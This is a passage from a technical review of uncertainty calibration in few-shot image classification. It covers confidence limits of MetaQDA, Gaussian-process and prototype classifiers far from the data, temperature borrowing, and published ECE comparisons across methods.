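$$z_k = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\lvert\Sigma_k\rvert - \tfrac{1}{2}(f - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1} (f - \mu_k).$$

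When each class has its own covariance $\Sigma_k$, the squared terms no longer cancel. At a large distance $t$ from the support set in direction $u$, the logit for class $k$ falls like $-\tfrac{1}{2}t^2\,u^\top\Sigma_k^{-1}u$. It falls most slowly for the class with the widest spread in that direction, so the classifier predicts that class. The gap between its logit and the others grows with the square of the distance, so confidence approaches 1 even faster than in a linear classifier.

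When classes have different variances, the classifier may favor the class whose mean is farther from the query. For example, if one class has a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2, the narrower class has a probability of 0.77 at $x = 1$. The two are equally probable at about $x = 3.6$. The wider class has a probability of 0.94 at $x = 5$ and is practically certain by $x = 10$, although the query is closer to the other mean throughout. These probabilities would be right if the distant queries were divided between the classes in the proportions that the Gaussians imply. But far from the support set, the probabilities depend entirely on the tails of the distributions, which nobody can estimate from five examples.

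### MetaQDA and the Student-t distribution

*Shallow Bayesian Meta Learning for Real-World Few-Shot Recognition* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2021) introduces MetaQDA, which adds a prior to quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA) and averages over the means and covariances that fit the support set. MetaQDA keeps the pretrained network fixed and learns only the prior, using episodes drawn from the base classes.

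The prior has four parts: a typical class mean $m$, a number $\kappa$ that gives the weight of that mean in examples, a matrix $S$ that describes the typical spread, and a number $\nu$ that gives the weight of that spread. Suppose class $j$ has $K$ support embeddings $f_1, \dots, f_K$ with average $\hat\mu_j$. The standard update is

$$\kappa_j = \kappa + K, \qquad \nu_j = \nu + K, \qquad m_j = \frac{\kappa m + K\hat\mu_j}{\kappa + K},$$

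$$S_j = S + \sum_{i=1}^{K}(f_i - \hat\mu_j)(f_i - \hat\mu_j)^\top + \frac{\kappa K}{\kappa + K}(\hat\mu_j - m)(\hat\mu_j - m)^\top.$$

(Zhang and colleagues print $m$ without the factor $\kappa$ in the formula for $m_j$. The two agree when $\kappa = 1$, its starting value.)

One version of MetaQDA takes the most probable mean and covariance and uses them as in ordinary QDA, so its confidence still approaches 1 far away. The fully Bayesian version integrates over all of them. The Gaussian density then becomes a Student-t density, which has much heavier tails:

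$$T_j(f) \propto \lvert A_j \rvert^{-1/2}\left(1 + \frac{(f - m_j)^\top A_j^{-1}(f - m_j)}{\eta}\right)^{-(\eta + d)/2}.$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the embedding, $\eta = \nu_j - d + 1$ is the number of degrees of freedom, and $A_j$ is $S_j$ times $(\kappa_j + 1)/(\kappa_j\eta)$. If the classes are equally common, the probability of class $j$ is its density divided by the sum of the densities of all the classes.

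A Gaussian density falls exponentially with the squared distance, but this one falls only as a power of the distance. When every class has the same number of examples, the power is the same for all of them. The distance therefore cancels in the ratio of two densities, which tends to a constant:

$$\frac{T_j}{T_i} \;\to\; \left(\frac{\lvert A_i \rvert}{\lvert A_j \rvert}\right)^{1/2}\left(\frac{u^\top A_i^{-1} u}{u^\top A_j^{-1} u}\right)^{(\eta + d)/2}.$$

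For round classes with scales $s_i$ and $s_j$, this simplifies to $(s_j/s_i)^\eta$ in any dimension. If the scales are equal, the limit is a uniform prediction. If they are 1 and 2, the probability of the wider class tends to $2^\eta/(1 + 2^\eta)$, which is 2/3 with one degree of freedom and 64/65 (about 0.985) with six.

With five examples per class, six degrees of freedom is a realistic figure. Zhang and colleagues start $\nu$ at $d$, which gives $K + 1$ degrees of freedom for $K$ examples per class. The prior is valid only if $\nu$ is above $d - 1$, so there are always more than $K$ degrees of freedom, and there can't be just one if there are any support examples. A 1-shot task starts with two, which limits confidence at distant points to 0.8. Fewer examples therefore lower this limit, which seems right. If training raises $\nu$, the density becomes closer to a Gaussian and the limit rises.

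Confidence rises to a peak, then falls towards its limit. With prototypes at −1 and +1, equal scales of 1 and six degrees of freedom, it is 0.73 at $x = 0.5$, peaks at 0.94 near $x = 2.6$, falls to 0.79 at $x = 10$ and is still 0.53 at $x = 100$. This decline is much slower than the RBF classifier's.

A limit below 1 can be a weak guarantee for classes that aren't round. Suppose two classes have the same determinant $\lvert A \rvert$, but one is 10% wider in the direction of the query. With a 64-dimensional embedding and six degrees of freedom, the ratio tends to $1.1^{70}$, or about 790, and the confidence tends to 0.999.

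In directions perpendicular to all the support data, the tighter class can get the higher probability instead. If $S$ is the identity matrix, its starting value, every class has the same width in those directions, and only the determinants of the spread matrices matter. Suppose the examples of one class double its spread matrix in five directions, and the examples of another class quadruple its spread matrix in five. For a query far away in a perpendicular direction, the first class then has a probability of 0.85, even though nothing about the query favors that class.

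### How a Gaussian process returns to its prior

Kernels can make the return to a uniform prediction automatic. Snell and Zemel use a separate Gaussian process for the logit of each class, all with a mean of 0 and the same kernel, which they compute from the network's embeddings. The difficulty is that the softmax doesn't combine neatly with a Gaussian prior. They replace it with the one-vs-each approximation, a product of pairwise comparisons:

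$$p(y = i \mid z) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} e^{-(z_i - z_j)}} \;\ge\; \prod_{j \neq i} \sigma(z_i - z_j).$$

The inequality holds because multiplying out $\prod(1 + a_j)$, with every $a_j$ positive, gives $1 + \sum a_j$ plus further positive terms. Each factor in the bound is a two-class logistic function, which Pólya-Gamma augmentation handles by introducing one auxiliary random variable per comparison. The distribution over logits is Gaussian given the values of these variables. The method alternates between sampling the auxiliary variables and sampling the logits, then averages its predictions over the samples.

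For given values of the auxiliary variables, the query's logits have mean and covariance

$$\mu_* = (AK_*)^\top M^{-1}\,\Omega^{-1}h, \qquad \Sigma_* = K_{**} - (AK_*)^\top M^{-1} AK_*,$$

with $M = AKA^\top + \Omega^{-1}$. The matrix $A$ turns logits into pairwise differences, $\Omega$ holds the auxiliary variables, and every entry of $h$ is ½. The kernel enters in three places: $K$ compares the support examples with each other, $K_*$ compares them with the query, and $K_{**}$ compares the query with itself.

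The query's distance from the support set affects the prediction only through $K_*$. If all the similarities in $K_*$ fall to a tenth of their values, the mean logits also fall to a tenth, and the support set reduces the variance by only a hundredth as much. When the similarities reach 0, the mean and covariance return to their prior values, $\mu_* = 0$ and $\Sigma_* = K_{**}$. All five logits then have the same distribution, so by symmetry every class gets a probability of 0.2.

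The one-vs-each products need normalising because they may not sum to 1. With all five logits at 0, each product is $(1/2)^4$, so their sum is 5/16. Snell and Zemel divide each product by the total when they compare likelihoods.

### Four ways to turn logits into probabilities

That comparison covers the formulas that turn the logits of a Gaussian process into class probabilities. Snell and Zemel drew five logits from a standard normal distribution 50,000 times and recorded the highest probability under four formulas. A single typical draw, with logits of 1.16, 0.50, 0, −0.50 and −1.16, gives the flavour of the results:

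| Likelihood | Score for class $c$ | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic softmax | $\sigma(z_c)$ | 0.30 |
| Softmax | $e^{z_c}$ | 0.47 |
| One-vs-each | $\prod_{j \neq c}\sigma(z_c - z_j)$ | 0.68 |
| Gaussian | density of labels ±1 around the logits | 0.71 |

Snell and Zemel call the logistic softmax underconfident before it has any data, since it rarely gives a confidence above 0.4, and they call the one-vs-each and Gaussian versions overconfident. The logistic softmax's formula limits its confidence. If a class has four rivals with logits of 0, it can't get more than 1/3, however large its own logit. The Gaussian likelihood treats class labels as the numbers +1 and −1. With a variance of 1, its score for class $c$ is proportional to $e^{2z_c}$, so normalising the scores gives a softmax with a temperature of one half, which is more confident than an ordinary softmax on the same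 logits. Snell and Zemel suggest that the one-vs-each version counts each pairwise comparison as separate evidence, so one labelled example in a 5-way task counts four times.

The choice of formula does not affect the classifier's prediction in the limit far from the data. The histograms show the confidence of single draws, but the classifier averages over draws. A single draw may give one class a probability of 0.68, but the five logits are interchangeable, so every class is equally likely to be favored and the average is uniform under all four formulas. The formula matters at intermediate distances, where the support set still has some influence.

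They also compared the four on the Iris dataset, which has three species of flower, using two measurements per flower and between 1 and 30 training examples per class. One-vs-each did well on accuracy and Brier score at every training set size. The Gaussian likelihood had the lowest ECE up to 15 examples per class, and one-vs-each did better beyond that. They inserted the average logits into each formula and ignored the variance, so the results don't show how well the full Bayesian average is calibrated.

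Ke, Cao and colleagues defend the logistic softmax in *Revisiting Logistic-softmax Likelihood in Bayesian Meta-learning for Few-shot Classification* (2023). They divide its logits by a temperature and prove that it becomes the ordinary softmax when all the logits shift far enough below 0. They report that a shift of 5 is enough in practice. In the typical draw above, that shift raises the highest probability from 0.30 to 0.47. This explains why Snell and Zemel found it helpful to learn a constant mean for the logistic softmax instead of fixing it at 0.

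The temperature gives less control than Ke and colleagues suggest. By their own theorem, if two or more logits are positive, a temperature near 0 splits the probability equally between those classes, so with two positive logits, confidence tends to 0.5. It tends to 1 only if exactly one logit is positive or all are negative.

### The kernel decides what counts as far

Everything about the return to the prior depends on $K_*$ reaching 0, and with Snell and Zemel's preferred kernel it often won't. They mostly use a cosine kernel,

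$$k(x, x') = e^{\alpha}\cos\bigl(g(x), g(x')\bigr),$$

where $g(x)$ is the embedding and $\alpha$ a learned number. A query whose embedding is a hundred times as long has the same similarities and gets the same prediction. The classifier returns to its prior only for a query perpendicular to every support example. Their network ends in a ReLU, so such a query would have to share no active feature with any of them, which probably never happens exactly with natural photographs.

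Snell and Zemel chose the kernel for its accuracy. These are their results for four kernels on 5-way tasks, in the version trained to predict the queries:

| Kernel | Birds, 1-shot | Birds, 5-shot | miniImageNet to birds, 5-shot | Handwriting, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 60.1% | 79.1% | 57.2% | 87.5% |
| Linear | 60.4% | 78.5% | 56.5% | 88.8% |
| RBF | 56.2% | 78.0% | 55.1% | 89.9% |
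| RBF on unit-length embeddings | 59.8% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 89.4% |

The ordinary RBF kernel is the only one of the four that returns the prediction to the prior at large distances in every direction. With five examples per class, it loses one or two percentage points of accuracy on birds but is the most accurate on handwriting. With one example per class, it loses about four points on birds. A hospital that expects out-of-class scans might reasonably accept that loss, but the comparison covers only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the RBF kernel improves calibration in practice.

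Applying the RBF kernel to unit-length embeddings loses the benefit. Two such embeddings are at most 2 apart, so with a length scale of 1 their similarity can't fall below about 0.14.

A linear kernel returns to the prior in a peculiar way. Kim and Hospedales use one in their Gaussian process, which amounts to a linear layer with Gaussian uncertainty about its weights. The prior covariance between the logits of two inputs is

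$$\beta^2\,\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x') + \beta_b^2,$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the embedding. The prior variance of a logit therefore grows with the squared length of the embedding. Far away, as in an ensemble, confidence approaches the share of draws of the weights that favour the most popular class. In a direction that no support example uses, each class wins equally often, so the average is uniform even though every single draw is almost certain of one class.

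This average needs many draws. Kim and Hospedales use 10, which they found sufficient in their experiments. But if each draw picks one of five classes at random, at least four of the ten pick the same class 57% of the time, which gives a confidence of 0.4 or more when the exact average is 0.2.

### The limits side by side

All these limits concern distance in the embedding, so none of these output layers can make up for feature collapse.

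The table gives the limit of the confidence for $N$ equally common classes. A perpendicular direction is at right angles to every support embedding and class vector. "Own derivation" marks limits derived here from the formulas instead of taken from a source.

| Output layer | Far away, most directions | Far away, perpendicular direction | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes, squared distance | 1 | Stays the same | Linear form from *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*; limits are own derivation |
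| Prototypes, plain distance | Constant below 1 | $1/N$ | Own derivation |
| RBF layer | $1/N$ | $1/N$ | Proof by Hein and colleagues |
| Cosine classifier | Constant set by angles and scale | $1/N$ | Own derivation from the formula of Gidaris and Komodakis |
| Gaussian classes, unequal spread | 1, for the widest class in that direction | 1, if the widths differ there | Own derivation |
| MetaQDA, fully Bayesian | Constant below 1 | Constant below 1 | Own derivation from the density of Zhang and colleagues |
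| Gaussian process, RBF kernel | $1/N$ | $1/N$ | Own derivation from the equations of Snell and Zemel |
| Gaussian process, cosine kernel | Constant set by angles | $1/N$ | Own derivation from the same equations |
| Gaussian process, linear kernel | Share of draws for the most popular class | $1/N$, with enough draws | Own derivation from the prior of Kim and Hospedales |

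## What a small support set adds to the problem

The limits of the output layers assume exact prototypes, but five other images of a class would have produced a different prototype. A small support set also leaves little data for checking the classifier's confidence, and such a small set can't supply features that the pretrained network doesn't compute.

### Noisy class averages

Suppose the embeddings of a class scatter around its true mean with variance $s^2$ in every direction. The prototype, which is the average of $K$ of them, differs from the true mean by a random error with variance $s^2/K$. A new query adds its own scatter, so its deviation from the prototype has variance $s^2(1 + 1/K)$. Under a flat prior, where all locations of the class means are equally plausible, the right density for a query is a Gaussian around the prototype with this larger variance. The fully Bayesian MetaQDA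 of Zhang and colleagues contains the same kind of factor, $(\kappa_j + 1)/\kappa_j$.

With prototypes at −1 and +1 and $s^2 = 1/2$, the log-odds shrink from $4x$ to

$$\frac{4x}{1 + 1/K}.$$

| Examples per class | Confidence at $x = 0.5$ | Confidence at $x = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.88 | > 0.9999 |
| 5 | 0.84 | > 0.9999 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.998 |

The correction acts as a temperature of 1.2 with five examples per class and a temperature of 2 with one example. Like any fixed temperature, it doesn't stop confidence from rising towards 1 as inputs move far away from the prototypes.

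This correction is often too small, because a flat prior takes the gap between two prototypes at face value. In a high-dimensional embedding, much of that gap can be noise. If the true means are a distance $\delta$ apart in $d$ dimensions, the expected squared distance between the prototypes is $\delta^2 + 2ds^2/K$. With $\delta = 2$, $s^2 = 1/2$ and 64 dimensions, that is 68 for one example per class, of which only 4 comes from the true difference. For two equally common classes, averaging over many support sets gives approximately:

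| Examples per class | Accuracy | Average confidence | Average confidence after dividing by $1 + 1/K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 5 | 74% | 93% | 91% |
| 1 | 61% | 96% | 93% |

With fewer examples, accuracy falls and confidence rises. The queries here come from the same distribution as the support set, so this overconfidence occurs even without distribution shift.

A better prior helps a great deal. Suppose the class means scatter around a known centre with variance $s^2/\kappa$ in each direction. If the two prototypes are equally far from that centre, the divisor becomes

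$$1 + \frac{1 + \kappa}{K},$$

and the flat prior is the case $\kappa = 0$. In the 64-dimensional example, $\kappa = 16$ matches the true distance between the means. The divisor is then 4.4 with five examples per class and 18 with one. MetaQDA learns its $\kappa$ from the base classes, which seems the right place to get it, but the novel classes may lie closer together than the base classes did. A prior learned from animals and furniture would then leave the classifier overconfident about five similar lung conditions.

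Small support sets also distort distances. A support example pulls its prototype towards itself, so its expected squared distance from the prototype is $ds^2(1 - 1/K)$. For a new query from the same class, the expected squared distance is $ds^2(1 + 1/K)$, which is 50% more when $K = 5$. A hospital that used its support images to set a "too far" threshold would therefore reject many ordinary scans. With one example per class, every support image is at distance zero from its prototype, so these distances can't be used to set a threshold.

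Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Few-Shot Image Classification*, model the noise in the similarity between a query and a prototype by treating that similarity as a Gaussian variable. They predict its variance with a small network and average the class probabilities over random draws in the training loss. They argue that the noise is more harmful because each episode has so few samples. But the small network receives only the similarities between the query and the prototypes, so it has no direct information about how many examples went into each prototype.

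### No examples left for calibration

If a classifier labels 20 of 25 new examples correctly, its measured accuracy is 80%, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 25}$, or 8 percentage points. Its true accuracy could easily be 70% or 90%. Reducing the standard error to 2 points takes 400 examples. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of calibration in models for geospatial images, reserves 400 examples just to fit the temperature.

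The classifier has also already been fitted to the 25 support examples. In a 1-shot prototypical network, each support example is its own prototype, so the classifier labels all of them correctly. A linear final layer can also label them all correctly whenever the embedding has at least 24 dimensions and the examples are in general position, even if the labels are random. Mattei and Loureiro's runaway temperature then occurs during training itself as the weights keep growing, and the final confidence depends heavily on how strongly the practitioner penalises large weights and when training stops.

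Practitioners usually choose that penalty for accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* does so deliberately, so that any miscalibration reflects the network and the linear layer instead of the penalty. That separation is harder to justify for a few-shot classifier because, without a penalty, the loss would push the classifier's confidence on the support set towards 1 regardless of how good the embeddings are.

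Leaving out one support example at a time gives a fairer test, but it is impossible with one example per class. With five per class, the prototype of the true class is computed from four examples and the others from five, so the test slightly understates accuracy. The standard error of the accuracy estimate is still about 8 points.

Recalibration methods that fit only one or two numbers can still work with few examples. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) recalibrated emotion classifiers on new text datasets with Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an intercept to the log-odds. On one dataset, about 50 random examples did nearly as well as the full calibration set. On another, where most labels were rare, 25 were enough if they included both positive and negative cases. On a third, more examples hardly helped, because miscalibration from a small sample wasn't the main problem.

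A support set always includes every class, so this requirement is easy to meet. But the 25 examples in this experiment were additional to the support set. They would double the labelling in a 5-way 5-shot task, and a hospital with 25 more labelled scans might prefer to add them to the support set.

### Borrowing a temperature from other classes

The alternative is to fit the temperature on other classes with plenty of labels. Zhang and colleagues did this for MetaQDA and its competitors, using episodes from the validation classes of miniImageNet. Their results with a large residual network include SimpleShot, which assigns a query to the nearest prototype after normalising the embeddings:

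| Classifier | Accuracy, 1-shot / 5-shot | Raw ECE, 1-shot / 5-shot | ECE with borrowed temperature, 1-shot / 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleShot | 63.5% / 80.3% | 39.6% / 55.7% | 4.1% / 1.8% |
| Linear layer | 64.9% / 83.2% | 33.2% / 36.8% | 4.9% / 2.3% |
| MetaQDA, fully Bayesian | 67.8% / 84.3% | 30.7% / 15.9% | 2.7% / 0.7% |

The borrowed temperature removes most of the error in every case. The remaining error is larger with one example per class than with five in all ten tested combinations of classifier and network.

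The raw figures are less informative than they look. SimpleShot is 80.3% accurate, so if it were overconfident throughout, its ECE couldn't exceed 19.7%. Much of its 55.7% ECE must therefore come from underconfidence. Its normalised embeddings probably keep the logits close together, so its confidence stays low while accuracy improves. MetaQDA's raw ECE is close to its error rate at both support sizes (32.2% and 15.7%), as it would be for a classifier that was nearly certain of every answer. If MetaQDA is that confident, its ECE falls with more examples only because it makes fewer mistakes.

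Other studies disagree about whether a temperature transfers between classes. In *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models*, Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) tested 35 models that match images with text and can classify images from class names alone, without labelled examples (zero-shot classification). A temperature fitted on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 also reduced ECE on altered versions of ImageNet with far more classes. The benefit levelled off after 40 to 50 calibration images. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) likewise found that the best temperature for a given CLIP model stayed about the same across datasets with 10 to 1,000 classes.

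Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP*, tuned CLIP on a few images of each base class, then fitted a temperature on those classes. On ImageNet, this lowered ECE on the base classes from 4.82% to 1.94% but raised it on new classes from 1.59% to 3.90%. The tuned model had been underconfident on the base classes, so the fitted temperature raised confidence on all classes and made the model overconfident on the new ones. *T-CIL* (2025) reports a similar failure in networks that learn classes in stages, when the calibration set contains only the newest classes.

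These findings are compatible. A zero-shot model treats all classes alike, so one temperature suits them all. Tuning on only some classes ends this equal treatment. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the validation episodes went through the same process as the test episodes. The network had trained on neither group of classes, and the classifier received a small support set for each. This suggests fitting the temperature on episodes that use classes the network hasn't trained on and that have the same number of classes and examples as the real task. The number of examples matters because the right divisor depends on $K$. In the 64-dimensional example with the informative prior, moving from five examples per class to one multiplies the divisor by about four.

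### Calibrators that adapt

A borrowed temperature can still be wrong if the new task is harder. Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, define a dataset's difficulty as its ratio of wrong to right predictions. They resampled one calibration set to several levels of difficulty and found that calibration on the original test data got worse as the two sets differed more in difficulty. Higher confidence reduces the loss on right answers and increases it on wrong ones, so the best temperature depends on how many there are of each.

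Their method fits one calibrator on the original calibration set and another on a hard version with ten wrong predictions for every right one. For a new, unlabelled test set it blends the two sets of logits:

$$z = \alpha\, z_{\text{easy}} + (1 - \alpha)\, z_{\text{hard}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{average confidence on the test set}}{\text{average confidence on the calibration set}}.$$

A support set is too small to provide the hard version. With five errors among 25 examples, the method would need half a correct prediction. Validation episodes could provide the hard version instead, and the 75 queries of an episode could provide the average confidence. But if the classifier stays confident on unfamiliar inputs, $\alpha$ stays near 1 and the method uses the calibrator for easy data, so it helps only when the classifier is partly overconfident.

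Wang and colleagues use the distance between classes instead. After tuning, CLIP was more confident about classes whose text embeddings lay far from those of the base classes. Their distance-aware calibration measures how much tuning moved each new class away from its nearest base classes. When the model predicts that class, the method reduces the logits by a matching factor. It needs only the class names, and it lowered the ECE of one tuning method by an average of 6.84 percentage points over 11 datasets.

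A later comparison in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues, 2026) found that distance-aware calibration lowered the ECE on novel classes for two tuning methods (from 12.45% to 7.00% and from 5.76% to 4.61%) but raised it for a third (from 3.71% to 4.47%). Ordinary temperature scaling helped with the first method and hurt with the other two. The temperature scaling results are hard to interpret, however, because their accuracies differ from the uncalibrated ones. Temperature scaling can't change accuracy, so the results must come from different trained classifiers.

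Another option is to use the untouched model as a reference. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) chooses a temperature, without labels, that brings a tuned model's confidence close to its zero-shot confidence. The method is for models that adapt to each test image without labelled examples. It would be less suitable after training on a support set, which should raise the model's accuracy and therefore the confidence that is warranted. In Sharifdeen and colleagues' tests, one tuning method raised base-class accuracy from 69.5% to 81.0%, so confidence held at the zero-shot level would be roughly 11 points too low. For language models, *Thermometer* (2024) and *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (2024) predict the correction for a new task from unlabelled examples.

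### Novel classes are already a shift

Even a perfect estimate of each class mean can't recover a distinction that the embedding lacks. Feature collapse is the extreme case. Perhaps more often, a network trained on the base classes represents the novel ones less well. Setlur, Li and Smith (2021) argue in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation* that standard few-shot benchmarks always contain this shift from base to novel classes, even when both come from the same dataset.

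Setlur and colleagues point out that the unit of few-shot learning is the task, and that randomly splitting 100 similar classes into base, validation and novel classes doesn't randomly split the tasks. If all the tasks came from the 100 classes of miniImageNet, a random 5-way task would avoid the 20 novel classes about 32% of the time. Ten tasks in a row would avoid them about once in 90,000 tries, and training uses thousands of tasks. If the tasks came from a much larger pool of classes, thousands of training tasks would cover far more than the 64 base classes. Neither assumption fits the benchmark, so its training and test tasks must come from different distributions.

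They measured the effect by testing classifiers both on new images of the base classes and on the novel classes. On miniImageNet, accuracy in 5-way 5-shot tasks was roughly 89% to 95% on the base classes and 75% to 81% on the novel ones. They didn't measure calibration, but a classifier whose confidence matched its accuracy on base-class episodes would be overconfident by about 14 points on novel classes if its confidence stayed the same.

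The shift also changes which method looks best. Prototypical networks beat a method based on support vector machines by 3.6 points when training and test tasks came from the same distribution and there were only 50 training tasks, but lost to it by 1.5 points on the novel classes of miniImageNet. A good result on novel classes therefore doesn't show that a method would do best in a hospital that draws all its tasks from one stable population.

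Validation classes are an imperfect substitute for novel ones. In one training run, accuracy was consistently higher on the validation classes than on the novel classes, and it held up after accuracy on the novel classes had begun to fall. Zou and colleagues warn about this difference in difficulty. The MetaQDA results suggest that it does little harm when a temperature fitted on validation classes is applied to novel classes within miniImageNet, but they don't cover a shift from everyday photographs to medical scans.

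The small number of novel classes adds another kind of sampling error, which more episodes from the same classes wouldn't remove. Setlur and colleagues took two classifiers whose accuracy over 120 unused ImageNet classes differed by 0.5 points, then compared them on random subsets of 20 classes. The less accurate classifier scored higher in 15% of the subsets.

### Whether strong pretraining is enough

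One objection is that only weak networks have these difficulties. A network pretrained on a huge, varied set of images has probably processed some similar to those in the novel classes, and may represent each class as a tight cluster. *Plex* (2022) made an early case that large-scale pretraining improves many aspects of reliability, including uncertainty estimates in few-shot tasks.

Tighter groups would help. In the 64-dimensional example with five examples per class, halving the within-class variance raises accuracy from 74% to 88% and average confidence from 93% to 96%, so overconfidence falls from 19 points to 8.

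Pretraining helps less when the new images are unusual. *Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical Vision-Language Models* (Basu, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) reports ECEs from 4.2% to 29.5% for medical models before any tuning, across ten combinations of model and dataset. On one set of chest X-rays, one model was right 49.7% of the time with an average confidence of 79%, while another was underconfident. Tuning on eight images per class improved accuracy but increased calibration error, and about 22% of the wrong predictions had a confidence of at least 90%.

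More examples per class don't reliably fix this. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of pretrained models for microscope images of tissue, compares a linear final layer with a small network on the same embeddings. On one lung dataset, with embeddings from a model called UNI, using more of the labels raised the linear layer's ECE from 0.213 to 0.313 but lowered the small network's from 0.144 to 0.086. ECE moved in the same directions with two other pretrained models, so the effect of more labels depended on the classifier fitted to the embeddings.

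*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) found no steady trend either. It trained a classifier on different shares of a dataset labelled by a language model and held back part of each share to fit temperatures. ECE was 9.6% with 10% of the data and 4.1% with 20%, but differences of this size also appeared between repeated runs. The classifier was overconfident by 4.8 points with 5% of the data, which left only 14 examples for fitting temperatures, and by 6.6 points with all of the data.

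## Tests built on few-shot episodes

The usual test of calibration under shift comes from research on classifiers with large training sets. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues corrupted test images with increasing severity and plotted accuracy and calibration at each level. The classifier stays fixed while the test images become less like its training data, so the plot shows whether confidence falls as fast as accuracy.

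Few-shot tests are harder to design because test inputs can be shifted relative to the pretraining data, the base classes or the support set. The main published tests use inputs shifted relative to the base classes.

### The state of the art with large training sets

Corruption is easy to control, but Roschewitz and colleagues warn that results on artificial shifts may not hold for realistic ones. Their 2025 study covers eight tasks with natural shifts and 420 trained models. In the mammography task, for example, the classifiers learned to rate breast density from about 170,000 images taken with one type of scanner. The shifted test images came from five other scanner types, or were a different kind of image from the original type. For each task, they compared six architectures trained from scratch with four or five pretrained models, and combined each of five training losses with each of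 ten ways of correcting confidence after training.

The most effective correction for single models was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the calibration set. Roschewitz and colleagues labelled each photograph as equally likely to belong to every class, then fitted a temperature as usual. This simple method worked at least as well as a more elaborate one designed for shifted data. Adding about one texture for every ten ordinary calibration images was a good compromise on most datasets.

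The method often made calibration worse on familiar images because the textures lower confidence on every input, whether or not it is far from the training data. Suppose a five-class classifier gives its top class a logit lead of 4 on every input, so its confidence is 0.93, and suppose it is right on 93% of familiar images. Adding one texture for every ten images, with the same lead, raises the best temperature from 1 to 1.23 and lowers confidence to 0.87 on every input. That matches an accuracy of 87% on a shifted test set, but it makes the classifier underconfident on familiar images.

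One of the tested methods, density-aware calibration, adjusts the temperature for each input according to how far its embeddings lie from their nearest neighbours in the training data. It helped substantially on the mammograms, made calibration under shift worse for some combinations on microscope images of tissue, and had little effect on several other datasets. Lowering confidence as distance grows therefore doesn't reliably improve calibration, even with plenty of data.

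Among models with no correction after training, those trained with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation were the best calibrated under shift. Both methods penalise confident predictions. Label smoothing replaces a target of 1 with a slightly lower value, and entropy regularisation rewards evenly spread probabilities. For models trained from scratch, the combination had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and on two of them it halved the ECE of standard training.

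Averaging three models also helped, especially when they were pretrained. Fitting an ordinary temperature to each model before averaging, without textures, gave better calibration under shift, the reverse of the earlier advice about textures.

Few-shot classifiers can use some of these methods, such as the pretrained networks and the averaging. The corrections are harder to apply because they need a separate calibration set. The mammography task's calibration set has 43,055 images, while a 5-way 5-shot task has only 25 labeled images, all of which are needed to learn the classes.

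### Calibration on 3,000 tasks

Snell and Zemel proposed testing few-shot classifiers for calibration, robustness to noise and out-of-episode detection. They retrained most of the competing methods themselves because published results included only accuracy.

All their methods use a small network with four convolutional layers. To test calibration, they draw 3,000 random 5-way 5-shot tasks from the novel classes and compute the ECE, the Brier score and the maximum calibration error, which is the gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst bin.

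The competing methods include several that work quite differently from prototypical networks:

- Feature transfer trains an ordinary classifier on the base classes and fits a new final layer to each support set. Baseline++ is its cosine version.
- Matching networks let the support examples vote on a query, with more weight for similar examples.
- RelationNet learns its own measure of similarity.
- Deep kernel transfer is a Gaussian process that treats class labels as the numbers +1 and −1.
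- Bayesian MAML keeps 20 versions of the final layer and adjusts all of them to the support set. Its "chaser" variant has a different training objective.

Snell and Zemel also trained two versions of each of their own Gaussian processes. They trained the network in the marginal version to maximize the probability of all the labels in an episode, and the network in the predictive version to best predict the query labels from the support set.

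Ke and colleagues list the resulting ECEs in a table next to those of their own model, a logistic-softmax Gaussian process with an adjustable temperature:

| Method | Birds | miniImageNet | miniImageNet to birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature transfer | 18.7% | 36.8% | 27.5% |
| Baseline++ | 42.1% | 39.5% | 31.5% |
| Matching networks | 2.3% | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| Prototypical networks | 3.4% | 3.5% | 0.9% |
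| RelationNet | 43.8% | 33.0% | 23.4% |
| Deep kernel transfer | 18.7% | 28.7% | 23.6% |
| Bayesian MAML | 1.8% | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| Bayesian MAML, chaser | 4.7% | 1.0% | 6.6% |
| Logistic softmax, marginal | 37.1% | 27.7% | 22.0% |
| Logistic softmax, predictive | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| One-vs-each, marginal | 2.6% | 2.6% | 4.9% |
| One-vs-each, predictive | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Ke and colleagues, marginal | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
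| Ke and colleagues, predictive | 1.8% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

(Feature transfer and deep kernel transfer have the same ECE and the same maximum error on birds, so one of these entries may be a copying mistake.)

The largest calibration errors come from underconfidence. Baseline++ labels 78.5% of the bird queries correctly, so overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 21.5%, but its ECE is 42.1%. If it is underconfident throughout, its average confidence is about 36% (78.5% − 42.1%). On the same assumption, RelationNet, which is also usually right, has an average confidence of about 34%.

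The training objective matters at least as much as the formula for the probabilities. Switching from marginal to predictive training cut the ECE of the original logistic softmax on birds from 37.1% to 2.4%. For Ke and colleagues' own model, however, marginal training worked better on all three tests. They use a faster approximation to the Gaussian process and do not explain why the result reversed.

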